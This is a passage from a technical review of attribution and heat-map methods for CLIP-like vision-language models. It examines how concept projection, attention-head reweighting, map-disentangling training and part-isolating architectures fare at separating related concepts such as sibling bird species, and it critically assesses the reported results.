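With a single reference $d$, step 3 reduces to $y - \cos\theta\, d$. For a linear method, this gives the same heat map as Finer-CAM with $\gamma = \cos\theta$, apart from overall brightness. The mean cosine between ImageNet names is 0.59, and at that value the projection subtracts almost exactly as much as Finer-CAM does by default. For two siblings with a cosine of 0.9, it subtracts about 50% more than that default.

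In Stable Diffusion, Bilgiç and colleagues apply the projection to the key vectors in the cross-attention layers and subtract only a fraction of the shared part. On ImageNet, that fraction was 0.1 with the lists they used most, so the altered vectors are still far from perpendicular to the references.

### The same photograph with different references

The values below show how the remedies change the maps for both invented birds on the photograph of A. The vector for "bird" is (1, 0, 0), and a ReLU would set the negative values to 0.

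| Query | A: body | A: wing | B: body | B: wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Minus 0.6 × sibling | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| Minus the whole sibling | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Projected off sibling | 0.375 | 0.97 | 0.375 | −0.31 |
| Projected off "bird" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Projecting B off A leaves a value of 0.375 on the body, even though B isn't in the photograph. Bilgiç and colleagues correctly say that the projection eliminates ghost signals by construction, but the residual still contains some of the shared body. Rescaling the residual to length 1 raises the body's value from 0.288 to 0.375. Since the wing is now negative, the body is the only bright part of the bird, and a rescaled heat map would show it at full strength.

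Projecting off "bird" gives much cleaner maps. B's is blank, and A's shows only the wing mark. But as with the stripped "sparrow" query, the same mark on a tree would match just as well.

The choice of reference concepts therefore decides the answer. Neither reference is wrong, but each asks a different question.

Real classifiers show the same dependence. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) split the features of an ImageNet classifier into ten automatically extracted concepts per class and measured how much each concept contributed to one class's lead over another. When they compared beagle with English foxhound, several important concepts strongly raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. One concept that looked useful for "beagle" when that class was considered alone favoured the foxhound in the comparison. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback,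 a less similar dog, more of the same concepts clearly supported the beagle.

They also tested whether removing a concept changed the lead as predicted. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the lead further in the predicted direction than removing random ones. But for beagle against foxhound, removing the top concepts also changed how much higher the model scored dogs than everything else. The concepts that best separated the two breeds were still partly about being a dog, so comparing sibling classes doesn't always isolate evidence specific to one of them.

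Comparing a class with a whole group may be harder than comparing it with one similar class. On ImageNet, using the convolutional network ConvNeXt, Elisha and colleagues found that Grad-CAM-style maps scored 22.72 against one similar class and 4.58 against all the other classes in the group, though the two scores use different formulas. They suspect that having many similar classes dilutes the distinguishing evidence.

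### Choosing rivals from the model's mistakes

CASE, the method from Williamson and colleagues, falls between Finer-CAM and the projection. It computes the gradient of the target's score with respect to the image features, then removes that gradient's projection onto the average gradient of three other classes. These are the classes the model most often confused with the target on a separate set of photographs. This seems a better way to choose references than picking names that sound alike, because it is based on the distinctions the model often gets wrong.

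A projection could leave nothing behind if the target's gradient pointed the same way as the average of its rivals' gradients. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no residual shorter than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This rules out a complete collapse, but a residual 1% as long as the original would also pass the check and might be mostly noise.

On all four ImageNet classifiers, CASE passed the paper's test of how much the maps for the model's first and second guesses overlap. This is partly a result of how the method works. When CASE maps the first guess, the classes it projects away will often include the second guess, and vice versa. This reduces the overlap whether or not the model uses different regions for the two classes.

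### Four lists and a similarity cut-off

Bilgiç and colleagues built their lists of reference concepts in four ways:

- The first list contains the other 444 classes in their ImageNet test set.
- The second adds related terms from WordNet, including broader kinds, narrower kinds and siblings.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the third, with 40 concepts for each class. Fifteen look similar to the class, 15 tend to appear in the same photographs, and 10 are broader or narrower kinds.
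- The fourth came from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using the same prompt.

The references exclude WordNet's synonyms because they can be too similar to the query. If a reference has a cosine of 0.95 with the query, the residual has a length of only 0.31, and rescaling it to length 1 multiplies any noise in it by more than three. Including synonyms lowered the mIoU by 1.33 points on average.

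As further protection, the method applies a similarity cut-off before the projection, discarding every reference whose cosine with the query is above a chosen limit. The drawback is that this removes the closest siblings first, because they have the highest cosines.

The limits were often surprisingly low. With the list of ImageNet classes, all the methods tested on CLIP used 0.5 or 0.55, but the median cosine between two ImageNet names is 0.61. For a typical name, the cut-off would discard more than half of the list, including its siblings. The remaining names are unusually unrelated to it, so projecting "Blue Grosbeak" off "teapot" and "truck" mostly removes what all names have in common and little of what birds have in common.

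The limit also varied between combinations, which would change the results for the invented birds. A and B have a cosine of 0.64, and "bird" has a cosine of 0.8 with each. LeGrad on CLIP with the Gemini list used a limit of 0.6, which would discard both references and leave the maps unchanged. With the GPT-OSS list it used 0.7, which would discard "bird" but keep the sibling, leaving 0.375 on B's body. Grad-CAM with the GPT-OSS list used 0.85, which would keep both references and leave B's map blank.

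Bilgiç and colleagues noticed that raising the limit above 0.9 often reduced the heat for absent concepts much further. They chose lower limits because they wanted to raise the AUROC while still locating the object that is present. This looks like a trade-off, since the references that best suppress the heat for an absent sibling also remove the most from the correct name.

### Subtracting the average of all classes

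CLIP feature surgery tries to remove what all names share, which Li and colleagues had noticed in the heat map for an empty text. The method multiplies each patch feature by each class embedding, coordinate by coordinate. It then averages the products over the classes, giving more weight to classes that match the image well, and subtracts this average from each product.

The formulas simplify. Let $x$ be the image embedding, $f_i$ the feature of patch $i$ and $y_k$ the embedding of class $k$. The value of the map for class $c$ at patch $i$ is then

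$$f_i \cdot \Big(y_c - \sum_k s_k\, y_k\Big), \qquad s_k = \frac{e^{\tau\, x\cdot y_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, x\cdot y_j}}$$

The method subtracts a weighted average name from the query. The weights are nearly equal in practice because Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2, so a class whose cosine with the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets only 22% more weight.

The effect of subtracting the average depends on the other classes in use. If the invented birds are the only two classes, A minus the average points in the same direction as A − B, so the body disappears from both maps. If there are 99 unrelated classes and one bird, the average contains very little that is specific to birds, so the map still covers the whole bird. Li and colleagues tested general collections with classes such as "bird" and "car", where the map should cover the whole bird. With a list of 200 bird species, the same formula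 would remove most of what the species share.

When there is only one query, they subtract the map for an empty text from the query's map. This can remove spots in the background, but there is no reason to expect the empty text's map to include what birds have in common.

The subtraction takes the same amount from every class at a given patch, so the highest-scoring species there stays the same. It does change how scores compare between patches and between photographs. On PASCAL Context, the mean average precision for finding all the classes in a photograph rose from 47.09% to 52.61%, which suggests that the shared part adds noise to CLIP's scores.

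Feature surgery improved the heat maps modestly. Changing CLIP's attention had already raised the mIoU from 15.76% to 43.47%, and feature surgery raised it to 46.28%. The contrast between the object and its surroundings rose from 31.15 to 34.32.

The map for a bird that isn't in the image can be misleading. Li and colleagues stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, rather than setting negative values to zero. With only the two invented birds as classes, B's map is negative on A's wing and 0 on A's body, as well as on any background patch whose feature is zero. Those zeros are the map's highest values, so stretching turns them into 1s, and the map for the absent bird would light up everything except the wing.

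### How much the projection helps

Bilgiç and colleagues tested their projection with four attribution methods on both CLIP and SigLIP, and with DAAM on Stable Diffusion. The table shows ImageNet scores averaged over all nine combinations, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good method should raise the mIoU when the named object is in the image and lower it when the object is absent.

| Reference list | AUROC gain | mIoU, present name | mIoU, absent name |
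|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 3.44 | 48.20 → 51.96 | 42.09 → 41.02 |
| ImageNet and WordNet | 3.47 | 47.98 → 51.40 | 40.12 → 41.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.87 | 48.20 → 51.61 | 40.12 → 40.27 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.61 | 48.20 → 51.34 | 39.90 after, 40.12 before |

With the Gemini list, which is their main choice, the mean AUROC rose by 4.87 points, from 70.65 to 75.52. But the mIoU for absent names hardly moved. An absent name still covers the visible object about as much as it did before, and the clearest improvement is in the maps for names that are correct. That is useful, but it isn't what a method against hallucinated maps promises. (The drop in the first row starts from a higher baseline than the others and ends above their baselines, so it isn't much of an exception.)

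The gains behind these averages also differ widely between methods. AttentionCAM on CLIP started at an AUROC of 52.68, barely better than chance, and gained 15.05 points with the Gemini list. The mean gain with that list would be 3.6 points without this combination. With the list of ImageNet classes, the same combination gained 22.52 points, and excluding it would reduce the mean gain from 3.44 points to about 1.

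LeGrad, initially the best method on CLIP, gained only 1.02 points with the Gemini list. With the ImageNet classes, it lost 2.13 points of AUROC and 3.36 points of mIoU for present names. Its mIoU for absent names fell by a similar 3.42 points, so the projection seems to have degraded both kinds of map equally. On MS COCO, LeGrad on CLIP lost AUROC with three of the four lists.

Deletion and insertion tests show a similar pattern. The gap between the two scores widened from 0.59 to 2.60 for AttentionCAM and from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM, but barely changed for LeGrad, from 6.60 to 6.59. On the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, LeGrad's AUROC rose from 73.72 to 73.91. The projection mainly improves weak attribution methods, and it adds little to LeGrad on CLIP in these tests.

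### Twenty images and random absences

Bilgiç and colleagues chose the number of references, the similarity cut-off and the threshold that turns a heat map into an outline separately for each combination of method, model and list. They used a grid search on 20 images, which is very few for that many choices, and looked for the largest gap between present and absent names.

The search appears not to have found the best settings. For LeGrad on CLIP with the Gemini list, it chose 27 references, which raised AUROC by 1.02 points. In a separate experiment with the same method and list, every number of references from 3 to 80 raised it by at least 1.78 points, and 5 references raised it by 2.54. Some other setting must have differed between the two experiments, so the size of the gain depends on details that can't be determined from 20 images.

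The gain in mIoU may also come partly from the choice of thresholds. Without the projection, the mIoU for present names is nearly the same with every list, and LeGrad's 58.66% nearly matches the 58.7% that Bousselham and colleagues measured with a threshold of 0.5. The thresholds for the projected maps vary, with 0.4 for LeGrad and as little as 0.1 for Grad-CAM on CLIP. If only the projected maps had their thresholds tuned, part of the gain comes from the tuning rather than the projection. The AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't use a threshold.

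For sibling species, the random choice of absent names matters more than either of these problems, because it rarely puts a close relative in the test. The cut-off also tends to keep close relatives off the reference lists that the method uses. The headline figures therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the projection can tell a Blue Grosbeak from a Grandala.

### Parts, birds and people

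The test on PartImageNet++ is closer to the problem of telling related concepts apart. The queries name parts of an object, the references are at most four concepts from the same category, and hand-drawn outlines show where each part is. With the projection, LeGrad's mIoU rose from 48.30% to 52.09%. When Bilgiç and colleagues added the projection to CHILI, which separates concepts in the image features, its mIoU rose from 43.42% to 51.10%.

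This is the best evidence that removing related names helps with closely related concepts. Pixel accuracy rose even more for LeGrad, from 76.55% to 88.37%, but any method that shrinks the map will score well on this measure. If a part fills 5% of a photograph, a completely blank map is 95% accurate. The mIoU is more reliable, and it improved by about 4 points.

The only evidence for birds is a figure showing maps for several bird concepts, which cover the whole animal without the projection and narrower regions with it. The figure includes no scores and no count of photographs on which the projection failed, so the examples show that the projection can work on a bird but not how often it does.

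The user study had a much clearer result. When a map used the projection, the 200 participants more often identified the object it was meant to show. They were also more confident in their answers and rated these maps higher after learning the right answer. All three effects had p-values below 0.001 and held across levels of education and experience with AI.

However, the projection had a considerable advantage in that study because its reference lists contained only the two objects in the photograph and one absent object. For a photograph of a horse and a dog, the method could remove "horse" from "dog" because the list already included the horse in the picture. The ordinary maps were made without this information, and a user with a new photograph and no list of its contents wouldn't have it either.

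## Changing the image features or the training

Changing the query can't separate two concepts if every patch of the photograph matches both equally well. The remaining methods therefore either draw the heat map from selected parts of the image encoder or train the model differently. Some methods aim to separate body parts, others attributes or sibling species, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. For example, a method that outlines the beak perfectly on every bird, whatever its species, wouldn't separate the species.

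### Reweighting CLIP's attention heads

CHILI, from Kazmierczak and colleagues, leaves CLIP's weights alone. It relies on the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the class token, so the final image embedding is a sum of everything the layers added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt had already used this in 2023 to split the match score into contributions from each patch $i$, layer $l$ and attention head $h$:

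$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h} + \epsilon, \qquad A_{i,l,h} = P\,W^{l,h}\big(a_i^{l,h}\, v_i^{l,h}\big)\cdot y$$

Here $a_i^{l,h}$ is the class token's attention weight on the patch, and $v_i^{l,h}$ is the vector that the patch passes on. The learned matrices $W^{l,h}$ and $P$ map this vector into the shared space, where $y$ is the text embedding of the query. The term $\epsilon$ collects what the method doesn't assign to patches, mainly the output of the feed-forward networks. Summing each patch's contributions over all heads and layers gives a heat map.

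CHILI first smooths each head's map with a median filter, which replaces every value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, such as those from high-norm patches. It then gives each head a weight for how well its map usually overlaps with hand-drawn outlines of concepts:

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

The average is over training photographs, each paired with the outline of one randomly chosen concept in it. The parameter $\beta$ controls how fast the weight rises with the overlap. The "object" map is the sum of the smoothed head maps weighted by $w_{l,h}$, and the "context" map is their sum weighted by $1 - w_{l,h}$. The full score is the sum of these two parts, the spikes that the filter removed, and $\epsilon$.

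Suppose one head contributes 0.6 on a bird and 0.1 on its branch, while another contributes 0.2 on the bird and 0.6 on the branch. With equal weights, the branch is 88% as bright as the bird. If the heads' usual overlaps are 0.5 and 0.05 and $\beta$ is 5, their weights are 0.92 and 0.22, and the branch is 38% as bright as the bird.

On ImageNet photographs, this raised the mIoU for whole objects from 57.14% to 60.22%. The Chefer method scored 47.47%, so most of CHILI's lead over it comes from the decomposition that CHILI starts with. For parts, the weights raised the mIoU only from 46.17% to 47.74%. Each head has a single weight for all concepts, so a head that outlines wings well also counts heavily in the map for "beak". (Adding the projection from Bilgiç and colleagues improved CHILI's part maps by much more than this.)

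Because of the same limitation, CHILI gives no special help in telling closely related species apart. Its weights don't depend on the query, and a map that is a fainter copy of another remains one after the median filter. If the "Grandala" map is a fainter copy of the "Blue Grosbeak" map in every head, it will still be a fainter copy after CHILI.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tested whether the object component of the score separates photographs that show a part from those that don't, using the same kind of photographs as in their earlier probe of CLIP. The AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance, rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet but only from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. They point out that photographs without the part are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher, so the test may underestimate both versions.

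When concept bottleneck models used the object score instead of the full score, their accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet and from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB. The researchers conclude that CUB classification relies mainly on the birds rather than their surroundings. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that the "beak" score now comes from the beak. Accuracy would fall just as little if the score still reflected the whole bird, as the near-chance result suggests.

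### Training the maps to differ

DEAL, an early attempt from 2024 by Li and colleagues, retrains CLIP to produce different heat maps for different concepts. GPT-3.5 first lists visual features for each class, such as "dark brown body" and "large, hooked beak" for a bald eagle. During training, the method draws a heat map $g(C_k)$ for each of the $K$ concepts of the class in the photograph. A separation penalty pushes these maps apart:

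$$R_{\text{disen}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Dist}\big(g(C_k),\, g(C_j)\big)$$

An anchoring penalty ties their average to the map for the class name:

$$R_{\text{local}} = \mathrm{Dist}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(C_k),\; g(\text{class})\Big)$$

Training minimises CLIP's contrastive loss plus $\lambda R_{\text{disen}} + \gamma R_{\text{local}}$. The distance between two maps can be the sum of their absolute differences. The maps come from the Chefer method for the transformer version of CLIP and from Grad-CAM for the convolutional version.

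On ImageNet, DEAL improved accuracy only when it used both penalties. With both, it reached 70.8%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses neither. Accuracy fell to 60.4% without the separation penalty and to 62.7% without the anchoring penalty.

How well the penalties work together depends on how the maps are scaled. Suppose a bird covers five patches and each of five concepts lights up a different one. If every map adds up to 1, the concept maps average 0.2 on each patch, which matches a class map spread evenly over the bird. If every map instead peaks at 1, the concept maps still average 0.2 on each patch, but the class map is 1 on all five. The anchoring penalty would then be lowest when all five concept maps are copies of the whole-bird map.

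Neither penalty specifies which concept belongs where, since swapping the maps for "beak" and "tail" leaves both unchanged. Only the contrastive loss, which uses captions listing the class and its concepts, can connect each name to the right place.

### How circular the gains are

Average disentanglability over five datasets rose from 0.400 for unmodified CLIP to 0.435, an increase of 8.8%. Localizability reached 0.661, 10.9% above the best competing model. Accuracy, averaged over the two image encoders, was 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. For the transformer, accuracy rose from 65.7% with unmodified CLIP to 78.8%, but most of that gain came from fine-tuning itself, which reached 77.7% without the penalties.

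The disentanglability result is circular, because the measure is the separation penalty, rescaled and computed on new photographs. An increase shows only that the trained maps also differ on photographs the model hasn't seen. The localizability result is less circular, because neither penalty directly rewards doing well on an insertion test.

More generally, training on heat maps risks improving the maps more than the model, because attention weights and gradients can change without much change in what the model's predictions depend on. Two useful checks would be to draw the maps with an attribution method not used in training, and to hide the beak and measure how far the score for "yellow beak" falls.

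The best evidence for DEAL comes from outlines of bird parts, which the training never used. On 299 photographs, the average overlap between heat maps and outlines (mIoU) rose from 10.49% to 15.69% for the transformer and from 6.31% to 12.04% for the convolutional version. Ordinary fine-tuning changed these scores by no more than 0.25 percentage points, so the improvement is real, although 15.69% is still a poor match to the outlines.

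Li and colleagues also tested DEAL on image retrieval, which doesn't require heat maps. They added five photographs of striped cars to 5,000 others and searched for "car with stripes". All of DEAL's top five results were correct, compared with one of CLIP's. For beakers with long necks, DEAL got five right and CLIP got two. CLIP seemed to associate stripes with zebras and long necks with giraffes. The results suggest that DEAL separates attributes from the objects that usually have them, but the test had only two queries.

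DEAL doesn't train the maps of sibling species to differ. The separation penalty compares only concepts from the same class, and the anchoring penalty uses the map for the species name as its target, even if that map covers the whole bird. DEAL also takes 8 hours and 6 minutes per training pass through ImageNet, instead of 4 hours and 6 minutes.

### Restricting each attribute to its part

Another approach builds the restriction into the model. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives a bottleneck model 12 learned vectors, one for each part of a bird. Each vector attends to the patch features of a frozen DINOv3 encoder to produce a summary of its part. A fixed table assigns 293 of CUB's attributes to parts, so the score for a wing colour can use only the wing summary. The other 19, which describe size and overall shape, use a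 summary of the whole bird.

The table can't ensure that the "wing" vector attends to the wing. The model therefore gives more weight to patches near each part's usual position, and a training loss pulls the centre of attention towards labelled points. Labelling points on only about 27 photographs, 0.5% of the training set, raised the accuracy of the attention's location from near chance to about three quarters of that achieved with full labelling.

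Species accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the fully supervised baseline, with or without labelled points. Ramachandram concludes that correct localization barely reduces accuracy. A less encouraging explanation is that the attention's location matters little because DINOv3's patch features describe the whole bird. DINOv3 had one of the lowest part specificities on birds in the tests of intra-object leakage. So the table controls which patch features a score uses, but not which pixels influenced those features.

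### Processing the parts in isolation

Aniraj and colleagues address this by first finding the parts and then processing each one separately. In the first stage, a frozen encoder computes patch features from the whole image, and the model compares these with learned prototypes to assign each patch to a part or to the background. In the second stage, another vision transformer starts again from the image and applies the early masking from their leakage tests.

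For four patches, two on the head and two on the wing, the attention mask is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 1 lets the patch in that row receive information from the patch in that column, and a 0 blocks it. Each part also has its own copy of the class token and registers, because a shared token would let information pass from the wing to the head.

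Assigning every patch to exactly one part prevents the first stage from learning how to improve its masks. If a patch is 60% "head" and 40% "wing", the model assigns it to the head. Raising 60% to 61% doesn't change the assignment, so the gradient is zero. Soft masks, which use the percentages directly, have a useful gradient, but they let some information pass between parts.

The solution is a straight-through estimator, which combines the output with hard masks, $H_{\text{hard}}$, and the output with soft masks, $H_{\text{soft}}$:

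$$H = \mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{hard}}) + H_{\text{soft}} - \mathrm{SG}(H_{\text{soft}})$$

SG leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The two soft terms cancel in the output, leaving $H_{\text{hard}}$, while the gradient comes only from the middle term, $H_{\text{soft}}$. The model therefore predicts from strictly separated parts but is trained as if the boundaries were soft.

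The table shows how well the discovered parts agree with labelled points, using the adjusted Rand index (0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement). The last column instead gives the share of chest X-rays in which the most predictive region touches the radiologists' outline, averaged over findings.

| Version | Birds | Faces | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 50.27 | 49.46 | 0.58 |
| Two stages, soft masks | 41.95 | 69.38 | 0.28 |
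| Two stages, hard masks | 71.01 | 80.34 | 0.56 |
| Two stages, straight-through | 73.93 | 97.51 | 0.76 |

Aniraj and colleagues attribute the gains to isolating the parts. With leaky features, a small patch on the head can supply information about the whole bird, so training doesn't push the model to outline the full head. Once the parts are isolated, a mask has to cover everything needed for the prediction. In their examples, the one-stage model often left out birds' legs, while the straight-through version found larger and more complete parts.

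The comparison with the one-stage model isn't entirely fair, because that model's encoder stays frozen while the second-stage encoder is trained. But the soft version also trains its second encoder, and it did worse than the one-stage model on birds and X-rays, so extra training alone can't explain the gains.

Part of the improvement comes from changing how the model keeps its parts distinct. Earlier methods pushed the feature vectors of different parts towards right angles. But a bird's head and wing often have similar colours, so the new version first subtracts the average of all the parts and pushes only the remainders towards right angles. This raised the bird score from 62.34 to 73.93. The approach resembles the geometry of "sparrow" and "bird", where only what "sparrow" adds to "bird" has to be at right angles to "bird".

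The full model processes 143 images per second instead of 310. Isolation also removes information that helped with prediction. Mean average precision for attributes fell slightly on birds, from 34.7% to 34.2%, and much more on faces, from 72.0% to 63.5%. Adding the scores from both stages raised these figures to 36.3% and 73.9%, above the one-stage model. But the combined score includes the first stage, whose features leak, so its explanation is no longer guaranteed to be local. The researchers nevertheless present the combination as a way to have both accuracy and strictly local reasoning.

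Isolation also doesn't guarantee that an attribute's score comes from the right part, because the model gives the most weight to whichever part scores highest for that attribute. If the head identifies the species best, it could also become the main source for wing colour, as Saralajew and colleagues found in local models trained on species-level labels. Isolation does let anyone see which part supplied the score.

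This method separates parts, and to some extent attributes, that are on a fixed list. It doesn't accept arbitrary text queries or compare species. To use it on "Blue Grosbeak" and "Grandala", someone would have to train a species classifier on the isolated part features.

### One learned vector per species

Prompt-CAM, which Chowdhury and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, does aim at sibling species. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* cites it among methods related to Grad-CAM. It keeps a pretrained vision transformer frozen and adds one learned vector, called a prompt, for each class. Each prompt attends to the image patches and produces an output vector $z_c$, and the score for class $c$ is

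$$s_c = w\cdot z_c$$

All classes share the same weights $w$. Each attention head gives a separate heat map, which shows how strongly a class's prompt attends to each patch.

Sharing $w$ encourages the prompts to attend to distinguishing features. In the example with two invented birds, suppose the prompts for A and B both attend only to the body. They collect the same information from a photograph of either bird, so any difference between their scores is the same in both photographs and doesn't distinguish the species. To tell the species apart, at least one prompt has to attend to a mark that differs, such as the one on A's wing.

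Prompt-CAM's attention map is closer to discriminative evidence than a plain Grad-CAM map, because the comparison between species shapes the attention during training. But the patches that a prompt attends to also contain information from other parts of the bird. If the body's features include information about the mark on the wing, a prompt can identify the bird while attending to the body. Prompt-CAM would therefore benefit from features that keep information about each part separate.

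The method also has trouble showing that a species is absent. Attention weights always add up to 1, so the Grandala prompt must place its weight somewhere even in a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak. A low score may correctly rule out a Grandala while the map still highlights part of the bird. The prompts work only for species in the training set, so the method can't explain CLIP's response to a new name.

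### Parts that several species share

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a bottleneck model that defines each concept as a part paired with an attribute, such as "head: streamlined front profile". One component compares every patch with every concept and smooths the resulting maps across neighbouring patches and related concepts. Another predicts a mask of the whole object, because a fish or a person elsewhere in the photograph might also have a streamlined head. The model multiplies each concept map by the object mask, pools the result into a concept score, and predicts the class from those scores.

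Both components learn from hand-drawn part outlines, including outlines for 70 of CUB's species. The concept list accounts for species that can't be distinguished by a single part. In the examples from *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, the California, Herring and Western Gulls share a body description, with a grey back and white underparts, and the California and Ivory Gulls share a head description. Neither description alone identifies the California Gull, but it is the only one of the four species with both.

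This is a sensible way to handle closely related species. If the bodies of three gull species look the same, identical body maps are correct, and the species can still differ in their combination of parts.

The results on birds show how much harder the task becomes when the species is unknown. Each score below is the harmonic mean of two mIoU values, one for species included in training and one for new species. One column gives the scores when CLIP's text encoder encodes the concepts, and the other gives the scores when the language model Llama 3 does.

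| What the model knows in advance | CLIP text encoder | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The bird's outline and species | 29.4% | 33.9% |
| The outline only | 12.4% | 24.7% |
| Neither | 9.8% | 20.8% |

When the model isn't given the species, it has to decide which of many similar heads or bodies it is looking at, and this causes most of the drop. Having to find the bird as well adds only another 3 or 4 points to it, so the main difficulty is still telling siblings apart.

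Llama 3 more than doubles the score when the model has no help. This comparison probably leaves out part of the whole method's gain, because the version with CLIP's text encoder seems to include the trained components too. That version finds objects in the ImageNet photographs with an mIoU of 91.8%, which would be remarkable for unmodified CLIP. According to the presentation of *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, the full method scored 30.9% on birds for part names without attributes, against 4.7% for the comparison model.

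Better concept maps didn't lead to better species recognition. With ten concepts per class, accuracy on CUB was 63.3% using Llama 3 and 67.8% using CLIP's text encoder. The concept scores are faithful only in that the model computes them directly from the displayed maps. The image encoder still mixes information between patches before it produces those maps.

### A blue-gray body and a red face

The method from Ozdemir and colleagues, called EZPC, explains CLIP's choice of a class as a sum over named concepts. It learns one direction $a_j$ for each concept in CLIP's embedding space and replaces the match between an image embedding $x$ and a class embedding $y_c$ with

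$$\sum_j (x\cdot a_j)(y_c\cdot a_j)$$

A concept contributes strongly if both the image and the class name match it. One training loss keeps each direction close to the text embedding of its concept, and another keeps the resulting class probabilities close to CLIP's. The contributions add up exactly to the new score, so they are faithful to the modified model but only approximately faithful to CLIP.

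The explanations are mostly sensible, with some odd exceptions. For the Cardinal, a red bird with a crest, the top concepts include a red crest and a red head, but also "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). Some concepts are things that usually go with a class but aren't in the photograph, such as a hammock for a picture of the sea.

Ozdemir and colleagues, who presented the method at CVPR 2026, also use the concept directions to draw heat maps, by multiplying each patch feature by $a_j$. They tested this on CUB's photographs of one species, the Indigo Bunting, with one attribute that fits the bird and one that doesn't:

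| Measure | "A blue-gray body" | "A red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point lies on the bird | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| Share of heat on the bird | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| IoU of the brightest 10% with the bird | 42.3% | 1.9% |

CUB has about 60 photographs per species, so the first row corresponds to roughly 58 hits for the true attribute and 1 for the false attribute. This clearly separates a present attribute from an absent one, and many of the methods above include no test of that separation.

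The test is still much easier than separating related concepts. It uses an outline of the whole bird, so a map that lights up the entire bunting passes. A red face is also very different from anything on a blue bird. The result shows that the method can reject an unrelated attribute, but not that it can separate two parts or two similar species.

The formula itself could do more. Replacing $y_c$ with the difference between two class embeddings, $y_c - y_d$, gives each concept's contribution to the lead of one species over the other:

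$$\sum_j (x\cdot a_j)\big((y_c-y_d)\cdot a_j\big)$$

The Blue Grosbeak would make a good test because it is blue like the Indigo Bunting but has chestnut wing bars. The map for "chestnut wing bars" should be blank on an Indigo Bunting and mark only the wings on a Blue Grosbeak. Scoring the map against outlines of the wings would show whether the method can find this small difference.
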